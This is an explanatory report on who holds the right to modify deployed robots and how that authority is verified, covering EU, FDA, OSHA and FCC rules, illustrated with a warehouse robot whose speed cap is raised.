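# Who may modify a deployed robot, and how that authority is verified

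## What counts as modifying a robot, and who may claim the right

A deployed robot is one in use outside its maker's premises, such as a warehouse vehicle, factory arm, surgical system, farm machine, household cleaner or automated car. Most are changed after they leave the factory. Parts wear out, owners want more speed or a different layout, makers send new software, and workshops fit tools that the designers never planned for. A modification is any change to a deployed robot's hardware, software, settings or learned model, including a repair.

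Robots move, often near people, so a bad modification can hurt someone who had no part in it. The manufacturer, the buyer and the technician who works on the robot may each plausibly believe that the decision to modify it is theirs. Law and contracts determine who may make a change, but this often differs from who can get past the robot's passwords, keys and software locks.

### Six kinds of change

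Routine maintenance keeps a robot in the condition its design assumes. Omron's *MD-series Platform User's Manual*, for example, calls for the owner of a self-driving warehouse platform to test the emergency stop buttons every week and clean the laser lenses every six months. This barely counts as modification, because it leaves the machine as it was. Repair restores something that has failed, as when a technician replaces a burnt-out joint motor in a factory arm. Changing a setting means altering a value that the software already lets users adjust, such as the no-go area of a robot vacuum cleaner.

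A software update replaces the program itself, including firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. A hospital engineer who installs a new control program on a surgical robot has updated its software. Replacing a learned model, which gets its behaviour from training on data, is a related but separate act. For example, the company behind an automated taxi might replace the model that detects pedestrians. Reviewers can compare two versions of a written program line by line, but two learned models may differ in millions of numbers with no readable meaning, so reviewers must rely mostly on testing.

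Rebuilding a robot changes how it fits together or what it is for, as when a factory bolts an arm onto a mobile base. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the international safety standard for industrial robots, does not cover the hazards of the base driving around, so the factory cannot rely on that standard alone.

These kinds of modification overlap. For example, a replacement part may come with newer firmware than the old one. Makers also use the words loosely. Doosan Robotics' *Maintenance*, a manual chapter from a South Korean maker of robot arms, includes repair and diagnosis under "maintenance". The labels also don't show how dangerous a change is. EU product law instead classifies changes by their effect, and treats anyone who makes a "substantial modification", one that affects compliance or safety enough, as a manufacturer.

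### A new sensor and a higher top speed

Suppose a warehouse runs a robot like Omron's MD-900, a low self-driving platform that weighs 249 kg with its battery, carries up to 900 kg and travels at up to 1.8 metres per second. The integrator, which installed the robot and fitted it to the site, capped its speed at 1.2 metres per second. The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it when a person or object enters a zone around it. When the scanner later fails, a technician replaces it. The technician also raises the speed cap to 1.8 metres per second, because the site manager wants more deliveries per shift.

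The new speed may be a more serious change than the new scanner, even though it takes only one number on a configuration screen and the scanner takes tools, a part and a trained person. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so raising the top speed from 1.2 to 1.8 m/s multiplies it by 2.25 for the same load. With a full load, the robot has a mass of 1,149 kg, and its energy at top speed rises from about 827 joules to about 1,861.

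Braking distance grows by the same factor if the deceleration stays the same. At 1.3 metres per second squared, the lowest emergency deceleration that Omron's settings permit, it increases from about 0.55 to 1.25 metres, not counting the distance the robot travels while the scanner and brakes react.

A robot that stops in time transfers none of this energy to a person, so the two changes have to fit each other. A protective zone long enough for a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second may be too short at 1.8. ABB, another maker of mobile robots, describes scanners that switch their protective zones according to the vehicle's speed and load. Even a genuine scanner is a bad repair if its settings are wrong. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 HW 2.0 SW 2.x* lists a particular scanner configuration file for one hardware and software version of the robot. Omron excludes the scanner's safety settings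 from the robot's ordinary restore function and refers owners to its representative for them.

The MD-900 has a separate safety controller that stops the robot above 1.9 metres per second, and users cannot adjust that limit. The new cap of 1.8 is just below the limit, so the controller allows it. The limit is there to stop a runaway machine and is unrelated to the integrator's reasons for choosing 1.2 at this site.

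Omron also says that owners "should" recommission the robot after changing its top speed, and "must" do so after an update to the safety controller's program. Recommissioning means running a guided test of the robot's safety functions, which covers a general health check, the emergency stops and any protective devices the user has added. A robot could pass this test and still be too fast for a particular aisle.

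### Who claims the right, and on what grounds

At least eight parties might claim a say over the warehouse robot. Their claims rest on different combinations of property, contract, safety law and technical control.

| Party | What the claim rests on | Where it tends to run out |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Safety law, the sales contract, control of software and keys | The maker has sold the machine |
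| Owner | Property | Software often comes under licence; workers have safety rights |
| Operator, who runs the robot day to day | The owner's permission, plus a key or password | Running a robot differs from altering it |
| Integrator | Contract with the owner, safety law for the finished installation, often an administrator's password | The contract ends, though the password may still work |
| Authorized dealer | Contract with the maker | The maker can withdraw it |
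| Independent repairer, outside the maker's network | The owner's permission and, in some places, repair law | Parts, software tools and credentials may be out of reach |
| Safety inspector | Safety law | Power to examine or stop a machine seldom extends to altering it |
| State | Legislation and court orders | Borders |

The requirements of the EU's new machinery regulation are aimed at manufacturers, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. A manufacturer can reasonably argue that it should not be answerable for a machine that strangers are free to alter. That argument is weaker when the person who alters the machine takes over responsibility for it, and manufacturers' own documents provide for this. Omron's *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide* (2019), written for a smaller series of robots, limits the manufacturer's declaration of compliance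 to the robot as Omron placed it on the market. A user who reconfigures safety components or parameters must assess the risk and declare compliance for the whole modified machine.

Integrators have a stronger claim than their place in the supply chain suggests. ISO treats an industrial robot as an incomplete machine and covers its integration in a second standard. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the US standard as having three parts: the robot, the application and the cell around it, and the use of that cell. These correspond fairly closely to maker, integrator and user. In the warehouse, the integrator probably knows why the cap was 1.2, while the maker may never have seen the building.

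Unlike the others, technical control confers no right. If the integrator goes bankrupt holding the only administrator password, the owner still has the legal right to change the robot's speed but has no means of doing it. A dismissed employee whose password still works can change the speed but has no right to do so.

### What makers demand

Doosan Robotics reserves maintenance for itself or a company it designates. Whoever does the work must keep the software's safety settings, fit an identical or approved part, send the old part back, document the repair history and assess the risk afterwards. Hyundai Robotics' *Maintenance* has nearly the same requirements, but also requires certified software and consumables and an entry in the robot system's technical file.

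Other makers are less restrictive. *Maintenance and Repair*, from the Danish arm maker Universal Robots, assigns repairs to the company but also allows trained people named by the client to do them if they follow the service manual. They must test and validate the safety functions afterward. Clearpath Robotics, which makes mobile robots, reserves work not described in its manuals for personnel it has authorized.

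Doosan, Hyundai and Universal Robots all sell arms that work close to people, and all three want a safety check after a repair. They differ on who may do the repair. Three manuals are limited evidence, but they suggest that restricting repairs to the maker's network is at least partly a business choice, and that testing afterwards is closer to an engineering necessity.

Omron's *MD-series Platform Safety and Unpacking Guide* makes the owner responsible for more. Omron prohibits repair with unauthorized parts, as well as any modification that may affect functionality without a complete risk assessment, for which the end user is responsible. It disclaims responsibility for risks from changed scanner zones, and it refuses warranty claims unless its own analysis rules out, among other things, "inappropriate modification".

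A demand in a manual is not a law, but it is backed by the warranty, by workplace rules that in many countries oblige employers to follow the maker's instructions, and by software that will not run without the maker's approval. Most repair disputes are about this software restriction. It is slightly strange that, under Omron's rules, the warehouse technician needs an Omron-supplied scanner and Omron's help with its settings, while the site can raise the speed by itself.

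### Checking identity, permission and files

Authentication means checking that a person, account or device is who or what it claims to be. *Impact of security on safety*, Karachristou and Clark's guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, gives the example of a username and password. A credential is whatever someone presents as proof, which can also be a physical key, a token or a certificate.

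The next step is authorization, which is deciding what an authenticated party may do. Karachristou and Clark's example is a welding cell with two roles. The operator loads parts. The developer has all the operator's privileges, plus administrative ones for updating and reprogramming the robot. A warehouse could divide its permissions in the same way, so that the technician's account can run a scanner test but cannot change the speed cap. A system can authenticate the technician correctly and still fail at authorization by letting the technician change anything.

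Some controls do not authenticate the person using them. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a mode selector that locks in each position, such as a key-operated switch, with access codes as an alternative. Turning the key shows that someone has it but does not identify that person.

Files need a different check because an update may pass through a cloud service, a dealer's laptop and a memory stick before it reaches the robot. A digital signature lets the robot detect changes made at any of these steps. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public. A program reduces the file to a fingerprint, a short number that changes if even one character of the file changes, and combines it with the secret key to make the signature. The robot's software then recomputes the fingerprint and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches it. Anyone with the public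 key can run this test, but only someone with the secret key can make a signature that passes.

The robot's software still needs a way to tell the maker's public key from an impostor's. A certificate supplies it. This is a signed statement that binds a key to a named person, device or company, and the robot leaves the factory with the issuer's public key already in its memory. A technician's laptop can use one too. It presents the certificate, then signs a fresh random number from the robot to prove that it holds the matching secret key. (The certificate that Omron's software prints after commissioning is something else, a record of a passed test that binds no key to anybody.)

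A valid signature on a settings file that caps speed at 1.8 metres per second shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the cap is sensible.

### Safety and security

In this field, safety means that nobody is harmed when people use the machine as expected. Expected use includes some mistakes: ISO covers misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. Security means that nobody is harmed by deliberate misuse of the machine or its access controls. The same edit to the speed cap can be a safety problem if a hurried manager made it or a security problem if an intruder did, and the person in the aisle faces 1,861 joules in either case.

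Safety and security depend on each other. Karachristou and Clark list physical safety among the things that protection against tampering must preserve. A speed limit, for example, can't protect people if anyone can change it. They also warn that security measures should not slow the robot's reactions, and that operators must be able to carry out emergency procedures quickly. Requiring a password for an emergency stop button would make it more secure, but the delay would be dangerous.

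Any scheme for controlling modifications therefore has to answer four questions, and the warehouse robot raises all of them.

1. **Who is asking?** The technician, the site manager and the integrator's remote support desk may all be using one shared login.
2. **What may they do?** Permission to replace a scanner need not include permission to raise the speed.
3. **Is the change sound?** Someone has to establish that the protective zones suit 1.8 metres per second, with a full load, on that floor.
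4. **Who can check afterwards?** After an injury, an inspector will want the old speed, the new speed, the date and a name. According to Compliance & Risks' *New EU Machinery Regulation Faces Implications of Emerging Technologies and Digital Transformation*, a consultancy's account, the EU regulation requires machinery to collect evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not. If only the maker can read that evidence, the owner and the inspector still have to take the maker's word for it.

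## When a change makes the modifier legally responsible

Safety law usually lets the owner decide who may modify a robot and places duties on whoever makes the change, so a company that alters a robot can be legally treated as its manufacturer. The clearest example is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Some older accounts, including the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), give 14 January, a date the EU later corrected.

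The Regulation replaces a 2006 directive, which still governs machinery placed on the market before the changeover, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains. Article 18, the rule on modifiers, has no exception for older machines, so it probably covers a robot bought in 2024 and rebuilt in 2028.

### The definition of a substantial modification

Article 3(16) sets several conditions, and a change has to meet all of them to count as substantial.

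The object being modified must be machinery or a related product, such as a safety component, that is already on the market or in use. The change can be physical, such as a welded bracket, or digital, such as an edited settings file. An industrial arm on its own is usually "partly completed machinery", because it cannot do a particular job until someone gives it a tool and a program. The definition does not include partly completed machinery, so the arm is covered only as part of a finished installation.

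The change must also be "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer". The test seems to be whether the manufacturer actually considered the change, since the Regulation elsewhere uses different wording, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", to cover what a sensible manufacturer would have predicted. Under the Regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover software updates that it foresees at the time of sale. Those updates then stay outside the definition, whoever installs them.

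An unforeseen change makes the modifier legally responsible only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, while risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. For example, fitting a blade to an arm that used to carry boxes creates a new hazard, and running the same arm faster increases an existing risk.

The definition is narrow because it covers only changes whose added danger requires certain kinds of protection. The danger must call for guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or for further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Suppose a factory moves an arm closer to a walkway. If a plain fence is enough, the change is not substantial, because the fence has no connection to the safety control system. If the fence needs a gate that stops the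 arm when someone opens it, the change is substantial, because the gate's switch must be connected to that system. The condition depends on the protection the change requires, even if the modifier does not install it, so a company cannot escape the duties by leaving out the gate.

Under the recitals, repair and maintenance are not substantial modifications if they do not affect the machine's compliance. Replacing the warehouse robot's failed scanner with an equivalent one is such a repair, provided the new scanner is set correctly. The Regulation does not cover a spare safety component that is identical to the old one and supplied by the machine's manufacturer, but a scanner from another supplier must meet the Regulation's requirements as a product in its own right.

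### What the modifier takes on

Under Article 18 of the European Union's Regulation, a person or company that carries out a substantial modification "shall be considered to be a manufacturer". The modifier must ensure that the machine meets the Regulation's health and safety requirements, draw up technical documentation, assess the machine's conformity, sign a declaration and affix the CE marking. It must also keep the documents for ten years and, if the machine proves dangerous, act and inform the authorities. The modifier makes the declaration on its "sole responsibility", so it cannot simply rely on the original maker's.

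These rules apply whether or not the modified robot is sold. A factory that modifies a robot and keeps using it is as much a manufacturer as a workshop that rebuilds robots for customers. The rules also apply whether or not the modifier had permission, so an intruder whose change met the definition would in theory have to give the authorities a declaration of conformity.

For most categories of machine, the modifier can assess its own work. The European Parliament lists six categories that need assessment by an outside body, two of which concern machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and whose behaviour can evolve by itself. A company that adds an interlocked gate to an ordinary robot cell can probably assess the change itself, but a company that substantially modifies a self-learning system for detecting people needs an outside body to assess it.

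Article 18 also limits the modifier's duties. If the robot belongs to a larger production line, the duties extend only to the machines whose safety the change affects, and the modifier need not repeat tests on the rest. A non-professional who modifies a machine for personal use is exempt. This exemption covers a hobbyist who modifies a second-hand arm, but not a self-employed carpenter who modifies one for work.

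Dealers face a stricter rule under Article 17. An importer or distributor becomes a manufacturer if it modifies a product in a way that means compliance "might be affected", even if the change was foreseen and requires no new guard. A robot dealer can therefore take on a manufacturer's duties by making a change that an independent workshop could make without taking on those duties.

### Two new speeds for the warehouse robot

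Raising the warehouse robot's speed cap from 1.2 to 1.8 metres per second keeps it within the range that Omron lets users set. The change more than doubles the robot's kinetic energy, but it is not substantial because the maker plainly foresaw this speed. Even if the site left the scanner's protective zones set for 1.2 metres per second, it would not become a manufacturer under Article 18.

The employer might well be breaking workplace law, though. The EU's work equipment directive, Directive 2009/104/EC, requires employers to keep machines safe for as long as workers use them and, in some cases, to have them specially inspected after modification.

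Suppose the manager wants a top speed of 2.4 metres per second and finds a contractor willing to replace the safety controller, which stops the robot if it exceeds 1.9. Omron's specifications do not provide for this change. With a full load, the robot's kinetic energy at top speed rises to about 3,309 joules, four times its energy at 1.2 metres per second. At a deceleration of 1.3 metres per second squared, the braking distance grows to about 2.2 metres.

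Whether doubling the robot's speed is a substantial modification depends on the protective measures it requires. The change is substantial if the existing scanner cannot see far enough and the robot needs a second one connected to its safety controller. It is also substantial if a tall load could tip over under braking and the robot needs extra measures to keep it stable. But if the existing scanner has enough range, the contractor only has to enlarge its protective zones. On a literal reading, the change is then not substantial, because nobody has added a guard or a protective device. An authority might well reject that reading, since the recital refers more broadly to "new significant protective measures".

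The answer for 1.8 metres per second is also less certain than it seems. If the integrator combined the robots with conveyors and declared the conformity of the whole assembly, the integrator is the manufacturer of that assembly. It may have foreseen speeds only up to 1.2 metres per second in its risk assessment. The new speed would then exceed what the integrator planned for, even though Omron had planned for it, and the site manager has to know which declaration matters. Even then, the change would be substantial only if it also required the protective measures in the definition.

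### Machines outside the Regulation

The Regulation does not apply to motor vehicles that come under EU vehicle-approval law, such as automated taxis. It also does not apply to aircraft, ships, trains, or farm tractors that come under their own approval law. Machinery mounted on any of these vehicles is generally covered, including a robotic crane on a lorry. The Regulation also excludes weapons, machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and research machines built for temporary use in laboratories.

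The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on electrical or radio equipment covers them, so it does not apply to the ordinary robot vacuum cleaner. Surgical robots are not among the exclusions. Under Article 9, however, more specific EU law applies instead of the Regulation to any risk that law covers, and medical device law covers many of the risks surgical robots pose.

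The rules are harder to apply to delivery robots that use pavements. Under its recitals, the EU Regulation covers road transport that has no approval law of its own, except for the risks of travelling on public roads. A change to the motor that closes the robot's lid would probably count under the Regulation, but a change to how the robot crosses a street might not.

### The 2026 amendments and two related laws

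The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. It changed Articles 8, 20 and 47, but not the definition of substantial modification or Article 18. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, these amendments also apply in Northern Ireland. Another amendment, on digital documents and technical specifications, had reached provisional agreement by May 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026).

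Two other EU laws, both from 2024, define "substantial modification" differently. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include most connected robots but not motor vehicles or medical devices. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk.

| Law | Change that triggers a manufacturer's duties | Who can incur them | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
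| Machinery Regulation | Unforeseen, more dangerous, and in need of the listed protective measures | Anyone except a non-professional changing their own machine | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Affects compliance with security requirements, or alters the intended purpose | Importers, distributors, and anyone else who then supplies the changed product | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | Not foreseen in the first conformity assessment, and affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Any third party that changes a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

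The Cyber Resilience Act is less strict for owners. A warehouse that installs unofficial firmware on its own robots and keeps them does not become a manufacturer, but a workshop that installs it and resells the robots can. The workshop's duties then cover only the part it changed, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. Security updates that reduce risk without altering the product's purpose do not normally count as substantial modifications. A substantial modification after December 2027 also brings an older product under the Act's requirements, so without this exception the Act would discourage repairs to insecure software.

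The AI Act calls the party responsible for an AI system its provider. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the newsletter datalawgy, lists three ways a company can become one: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

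Most of this no longer applies to robots that count as machinery. The European Union moved them to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply, and the rule on modifiers is not one of them. The Commission must instead add AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment lists the AI Act articles that these requirements must reflect, but the list omits the original provider's duty to help the modifier, and Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent. A warehouse that retrains its robot's person-detection model could therefore become the manufacturer without any right under either provision to the test data it needs.

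Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the change leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. They describe an AI-assisted forklift that fails to brake for a person and leaves no record of why. Their complaint about timing is only partly right. The AI Act's requirements for other regulated products do not apply until August 2028 either, so if the Commission meets its deadline, the requirements for machinery will apply no later than those. The stronger worry is that nobody yet knows how much of the original protection the new requirements will contain.

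### Servicing and remanufacturing a surgical robot

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical robots as medical devices. Its 2024 guidance, *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices*, distinguishes servicing from remanufacturing. Servicing is repair or maintenance that returns a device to the original manufacturer's safety and performance specifications, for its original use. Remanufacturing is any work that significantly changes those specifications or the intended use.

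Replacing a worn motor with an equivalent one is normally servicing, and so is reinstalling the manufacturer's software. Reprogramming a surgical arm to push harder than its specification allows is remanufacturing. The FDA classifies the work by its effect on the device, so a technician's job title or contract with the manufacturer makes no difference. Small changes can add up, so the FDA recommends assessing their combined effect and recording the reasons for the decision.

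A remanufacturer takes on the obligations of a manufacturer. It has to register with the FDA, list the device, run a quality management system and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. It may also need FDA clearance or approval before it sells the changed device. The agency has generally not imposed these requirements on independent firms that only service devices. The classification therefore matters a great deal to repair companies, and it has come up in litigation over surgical robot instruments.

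The American test is simpler than the European one. It compares the robot with its specifications before and after the work, regardless of whether the manufacturer foresaw the change or the result needs a new guard. Much then depends on the meaning of "significantly" and on whether an independent repairer can find out the specifications.

### Authorized employees and changed robot cells

The US lockout rule comes closer to naming who may work on a robot. Lockout means cutting off a machine's energy and locking the switch off so that nobody can restart the machine during the work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces the rule, which defines an "authorized employee" as a person who locks out a machine to service or maintain it. Modifying a machine counts as servicing it. The employer must train authorized employees to recognise the machine's sources of hazardous energy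 and to isolate them. Pressing the robot's stop button is not enough, because a control circuit does not isolate energy. Normally, only the employee who attached a lock may remove it.

"Authorized" has a narrow meaning here, because the rule protects the worker during the job and has little to do with whether the change is sound. An authorized employee could lock out the warehouse robot, fit an unsuitable scanner, remove the lock and still have followed the lockout procedure. A manager who raises the speed cap from an office computer probably does not need to be an authorized employee, since the job exposes nobody to an unexpected start during servicing.

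European workplace law has a rough counterpart in Directive 2009/104/EC, which requires employers to designate the workers who repair or modify equipment with specific risks. The maker has no veto over the employer's choice.

For industrial arms, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gives more engineering detail. Its second part, on robot applications and cells, starts from a risk assessment of the particular task, after which the integrator chooses and validates protective measures. A factory that changes the tool, speed or layout is in effect doing an integrator's work, so it has to revisit the risk assessment, revalidate the affected safety functions and update the cell's documents. The standard also now incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, including limits on the force and pressure of contact. Someone who speeds up such an arm may need to measure that force and pressure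 again.

ISO cannot enforce the standard, but a contract can make it binding. EU law also gives manufacturers a reason to follow standards that the EU has officially listed, because a machine that complies with one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

### Relying on modifiers to recognise the change

There is a good case for regulating modifiers through legal responsibility rather than prior approval. An owner whose supplier has gone bankrupt can still have a robot altered without needing anyone's consent. Requiring approval for every change would delay thousands of harmless ones, and the people at a site often understand its aisles and its work better than the maker does. Becoming legally responsible for the result also gives a modifier a reason to be careful.

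All of this depends on modifiers knowing when a change makes them legally responsible. In a 2018 report to Congress, the FDA found too little evidence of a widespread public health problem with medical device servicing to justify new requirements. But it concluded that most of the complaints and adverse event reports blaming poor servicing concerned remanufacturing. Those reports suggest that people who work with medical devices often confuse the two.

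Software changes make it harder to tell when the modifier becomes legally responsible. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a personnel department that uses the vendor's settings screen to change how an AI system scores job applicants. This may change the system's risks even though nobody has altered its code or training data. The speed cap on the warehouse robot is a similar case. Schnurr also describes a hospital where a routine update to one vendor's risk score could make another vendor's warning system less accurate, even though nobody had altered the second system. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act.

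Owners may also have difficulty telling whether a modification makes them legally responsible. It can do so only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, and the record of what the manufacturer foresaw may be in its technical documentation, which the Machinery Regulation requires it to show to authorities but not to customers. Owners receive the instructions and the declaration of conformity, or a link to them, and must infer from these what the manufacturer foresaw.

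Manufacturers also have some choice about which changes they foresee. Schnurr makes this point about AI providers, who can define their first assessment broadly or narrowly and so decide who bears the cost of later changes. Robot makers are in much the same position. A maker that assesses speeds up to 1.8 metres per second answers for the design across that range, while one that stops at 1.2 leaves higher speeds to the owner. Listing the foreseen changes in the manual would cost makers little and settle many doubtful cases.

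Enforcement is likely to come late. Article 18 does not require a modifier to notify an authority before restarting the robot. An inspector can ask for the new declaration of conformity, but a company that never recognised its change as substantial will not have written one. The inspector may also have no reason to visit until someone is hurt. According to *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, in the Spanish trade magazine Interempresas, the duty to collect evidence of software interventions applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027. How well authorities will use that evidence is unknown, and the Commission's first evaluation of the Regulation is not due until July 2028.

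Claims for compensation may have more effect than inspections. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. An injured person can then sue the modifier without proving negligence, but the modifier is not liable if they show that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect.

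## National security limits on updating foreign-made robots

The laws described so far regulate a change according to its effect on the machine. Since July 2026, the United States has also restricted changes to many mobile robots because of where they were built. The restriction works through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone may import, market or sell them in the country.

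### How radio approval came to govern changes

FCC approval exists mainly to stop devices from interfering with radio signals. The agency calls it "equipment authorization", which is unrelated to what a user's account may do. Under certification, the stricter of its two main procedures, a private body recognised by the FCC reviews a company's application and supporting data. The company that receives approval, called the grantee, is responsible for the device's compliance.

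The FCC allows "permissive changes" to an approved device without a new application. A Class I change does not degrade the characteristics that the manufacturer reported and the FCC accepted. It generally requires no filing, and many security patches fall into this class. A Class II change affects those characteristics but keeps the device within the FCC's limits. The grantee must submit test results and wait for an acknowledgement before marketing the modified equipment.

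These rules became a security tool through the Covered List, which identifies communications equipment and services that national security authorities consider an unacceptable risk. The first entries, in 2021, named companies such as Huawei and ZTE, and in November 2022 the FCC stopped approving new equipment on the list. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2025), a rule the FCC adopted that October, extended the ban to changes in equipment the agency had already approved. The ban covers even Class I changes, which need no application, because the FCC reasoned that it still approves them "by rule", and Congress had told it to stop approving covered equipment.

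The rule took effect on 26 December 2025, as the list was starting to cover whole categories of products based on where they were produced. The FCC added foreign-made drones on 22 December, foreign-made consumer routers on 23 March 2026 and "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" on 28 July. Each listing applied the 2025 rule to products that people already owned, so without an exception, the maker of a listed robot could not even patch it.

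### Which robots the listing covers

The FCC (2026) took its definition of an advanced robotic device from a National Security Determination, which a group of agencies convened by the White House had sent it the day before. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, a law firm's analysis, sets out four elements, all of which a mobile machine must meet:

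1. **Movement.** It is capable of locomotion, navigation, obstacle avoidance or other movement on the ground.
2. **Distance.** It operates away from a human operator, in response to commands, sensor data or both.
3. **Weight.** It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking or ground station.
4. **Equipment.** It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote command. The software may run on the robot or elsewhere, and it includes firmware and the numerical weights of learned models.

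These thresholds are low. Ordinary Wi-Fi is many times faster than 200 kilobits per second, and a light household robot can pass the weight threshold once its dock is counted. The FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums and lawn mowers are covered if they meet the definition, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

The definition excludes fixed industrial and medical arms, and medical devices such as surgical robots, artificial limbs and powered wheelchairs. It also excludes connected vehicles of any weight, which should keep out most automated taxis. Rail vehicles, underwater vehicles and drones, which have their own entry, are also excluded. An arm mounted on a mobile base is no longer excluded. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the listing, counts these combinations as covered robots.

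K&L Gates suggested in early August that a warehouse automated guided vehicle, which carries goods along a set route, might be outside the listing. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports that the FCC issued guidance on 20 August that automated guided vehicles may be covered even if they follow predefined paths, because they still operate at a distance from a person. The guidance did not change the definition.

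A robot must also be "foreign-produced", and the determination's test for this comes from government purchasing rules. A robot counts as domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029. (K&L Gates gives 70%, but the purchasing rule sets 75%.) A robot assembled in Ohio with $10,000 worth of components, $6,000 of them American, would therefore be foreign-produced, even if the rest came from allied countries. According to *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the test gives no credit for allied parts.

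The warehouse robot from the earlier examples would meet all four elements, assuming it has an ordinary wireless connection. Only the location of its factory and the cost of its parts could keep it off the list.

### Conditional approval

A maker can still sell a new foreign-produced model if the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, finds that the robot does not pose the risks described in the determination. The FCC forwards the application but does not take part in the decision.

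Much of the application concerns manufacturing. The applicant must list every component with its country of origin, name whoever is responsible for software updates, and disclose each owner of 5% or more. It must also submit a timetable for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment, and report on its progress every quarter. Applications are due by 1 January 2028. The department has no deadline to respond, and Squire Patton Boggs found no provision for an appeal.

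Conditional approval takes the robot off the Covered List, so its maker should again be able to make permissive changes, including hardware changes, under the ordinary rules. A manufacturer that expects to redesign parts over a robot's lifetime may value this nearly as much as the right to sell the robot.

### Changing a robot that already has approval

On the day of the listing, the FCC avoided an immediate ban on patches by issuing a waiver, a decision not to apply a rule in certain cases. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026, DA 26-789) allows robots approved before 28 July 2026 to receive software and firmware updates "that mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver applies to both Class I and Class II changes, and the grantee must still meet the usual testing and filing requirements.

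The FCC includes all updates that "ensure the continued functionality" of the device, such as patches for vulnerabilities and updates that keep a robot compatible with different operating systems. A new version of a person-detection model would probably qualify if it prevents collisions, since the listing treats model weights as software. An update that only adds a feature, such as a new way of stacking pallets, is harder to classify. Since Class I changes generally need no filing, the maker will often have to decide for itself whether such an update qualifies.

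The waiver does not cover hardware changes. If the supplier of the warehouse robot's laser scanner stops making it, the robot's maker can keep patching the old scanner's firmware but needs a separate waiver to build the approved model with a different scanner. The law firm Cooley (2026), which has handled conditional approvals, derives three conditions for such waivers from router cases. The change should not improve the device's performance or alter its functions, should not be used to market a distinct model, and should not replace an American component with a foreign one. A scanner with a longer range might be refused under the first condition.

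AT&T, a telephone company, petitioned for a waiver for routers in May 2026, according to an order by the FCC (2026), and Verizon obtained one in June. The first waiver for a robot came in October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that it went to Intel for its foreign-made factory robots. The FCC can therefore grant exceptions to the bar on hardware changes, but each one requires a petition and a decision by the agency.

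### What an owner may still repair

The listing applies to companies that seek or hold FCC approval, and to those that import or sell robots. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the listing does not affect devices people have already bought, and shops may keep selling previously approved models. The federal government may also continue to buy and use listed robots.

None of the July notices forbids owners from repairing their robots. The 2025 rule describes modifications as changes in a device's "design, circuitry, or construction". A technician who replaces a failed scanner with the same model changes none of these, so the ban on permissive changes should not apply. Unlike the entry for drones, the robot entry does not list components separately. Sidley notes that an actuator or battery sold on its own is not covered, so the listing does not restrict the sale of most spare parts.

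It is less clear whether an owner may fit a different scanner. Doing so changes the robot's construction, but the notices cover what grantees may do and don't address changes to a single machine in someone's warehouse. The FCC can in some cases hold the party that modifies a device responsible for its compliance, including when the device was approved through a supplier's own declaration. An owner planning more than a like-for-like replacement would be wise to ask the FCC or the grantee first.

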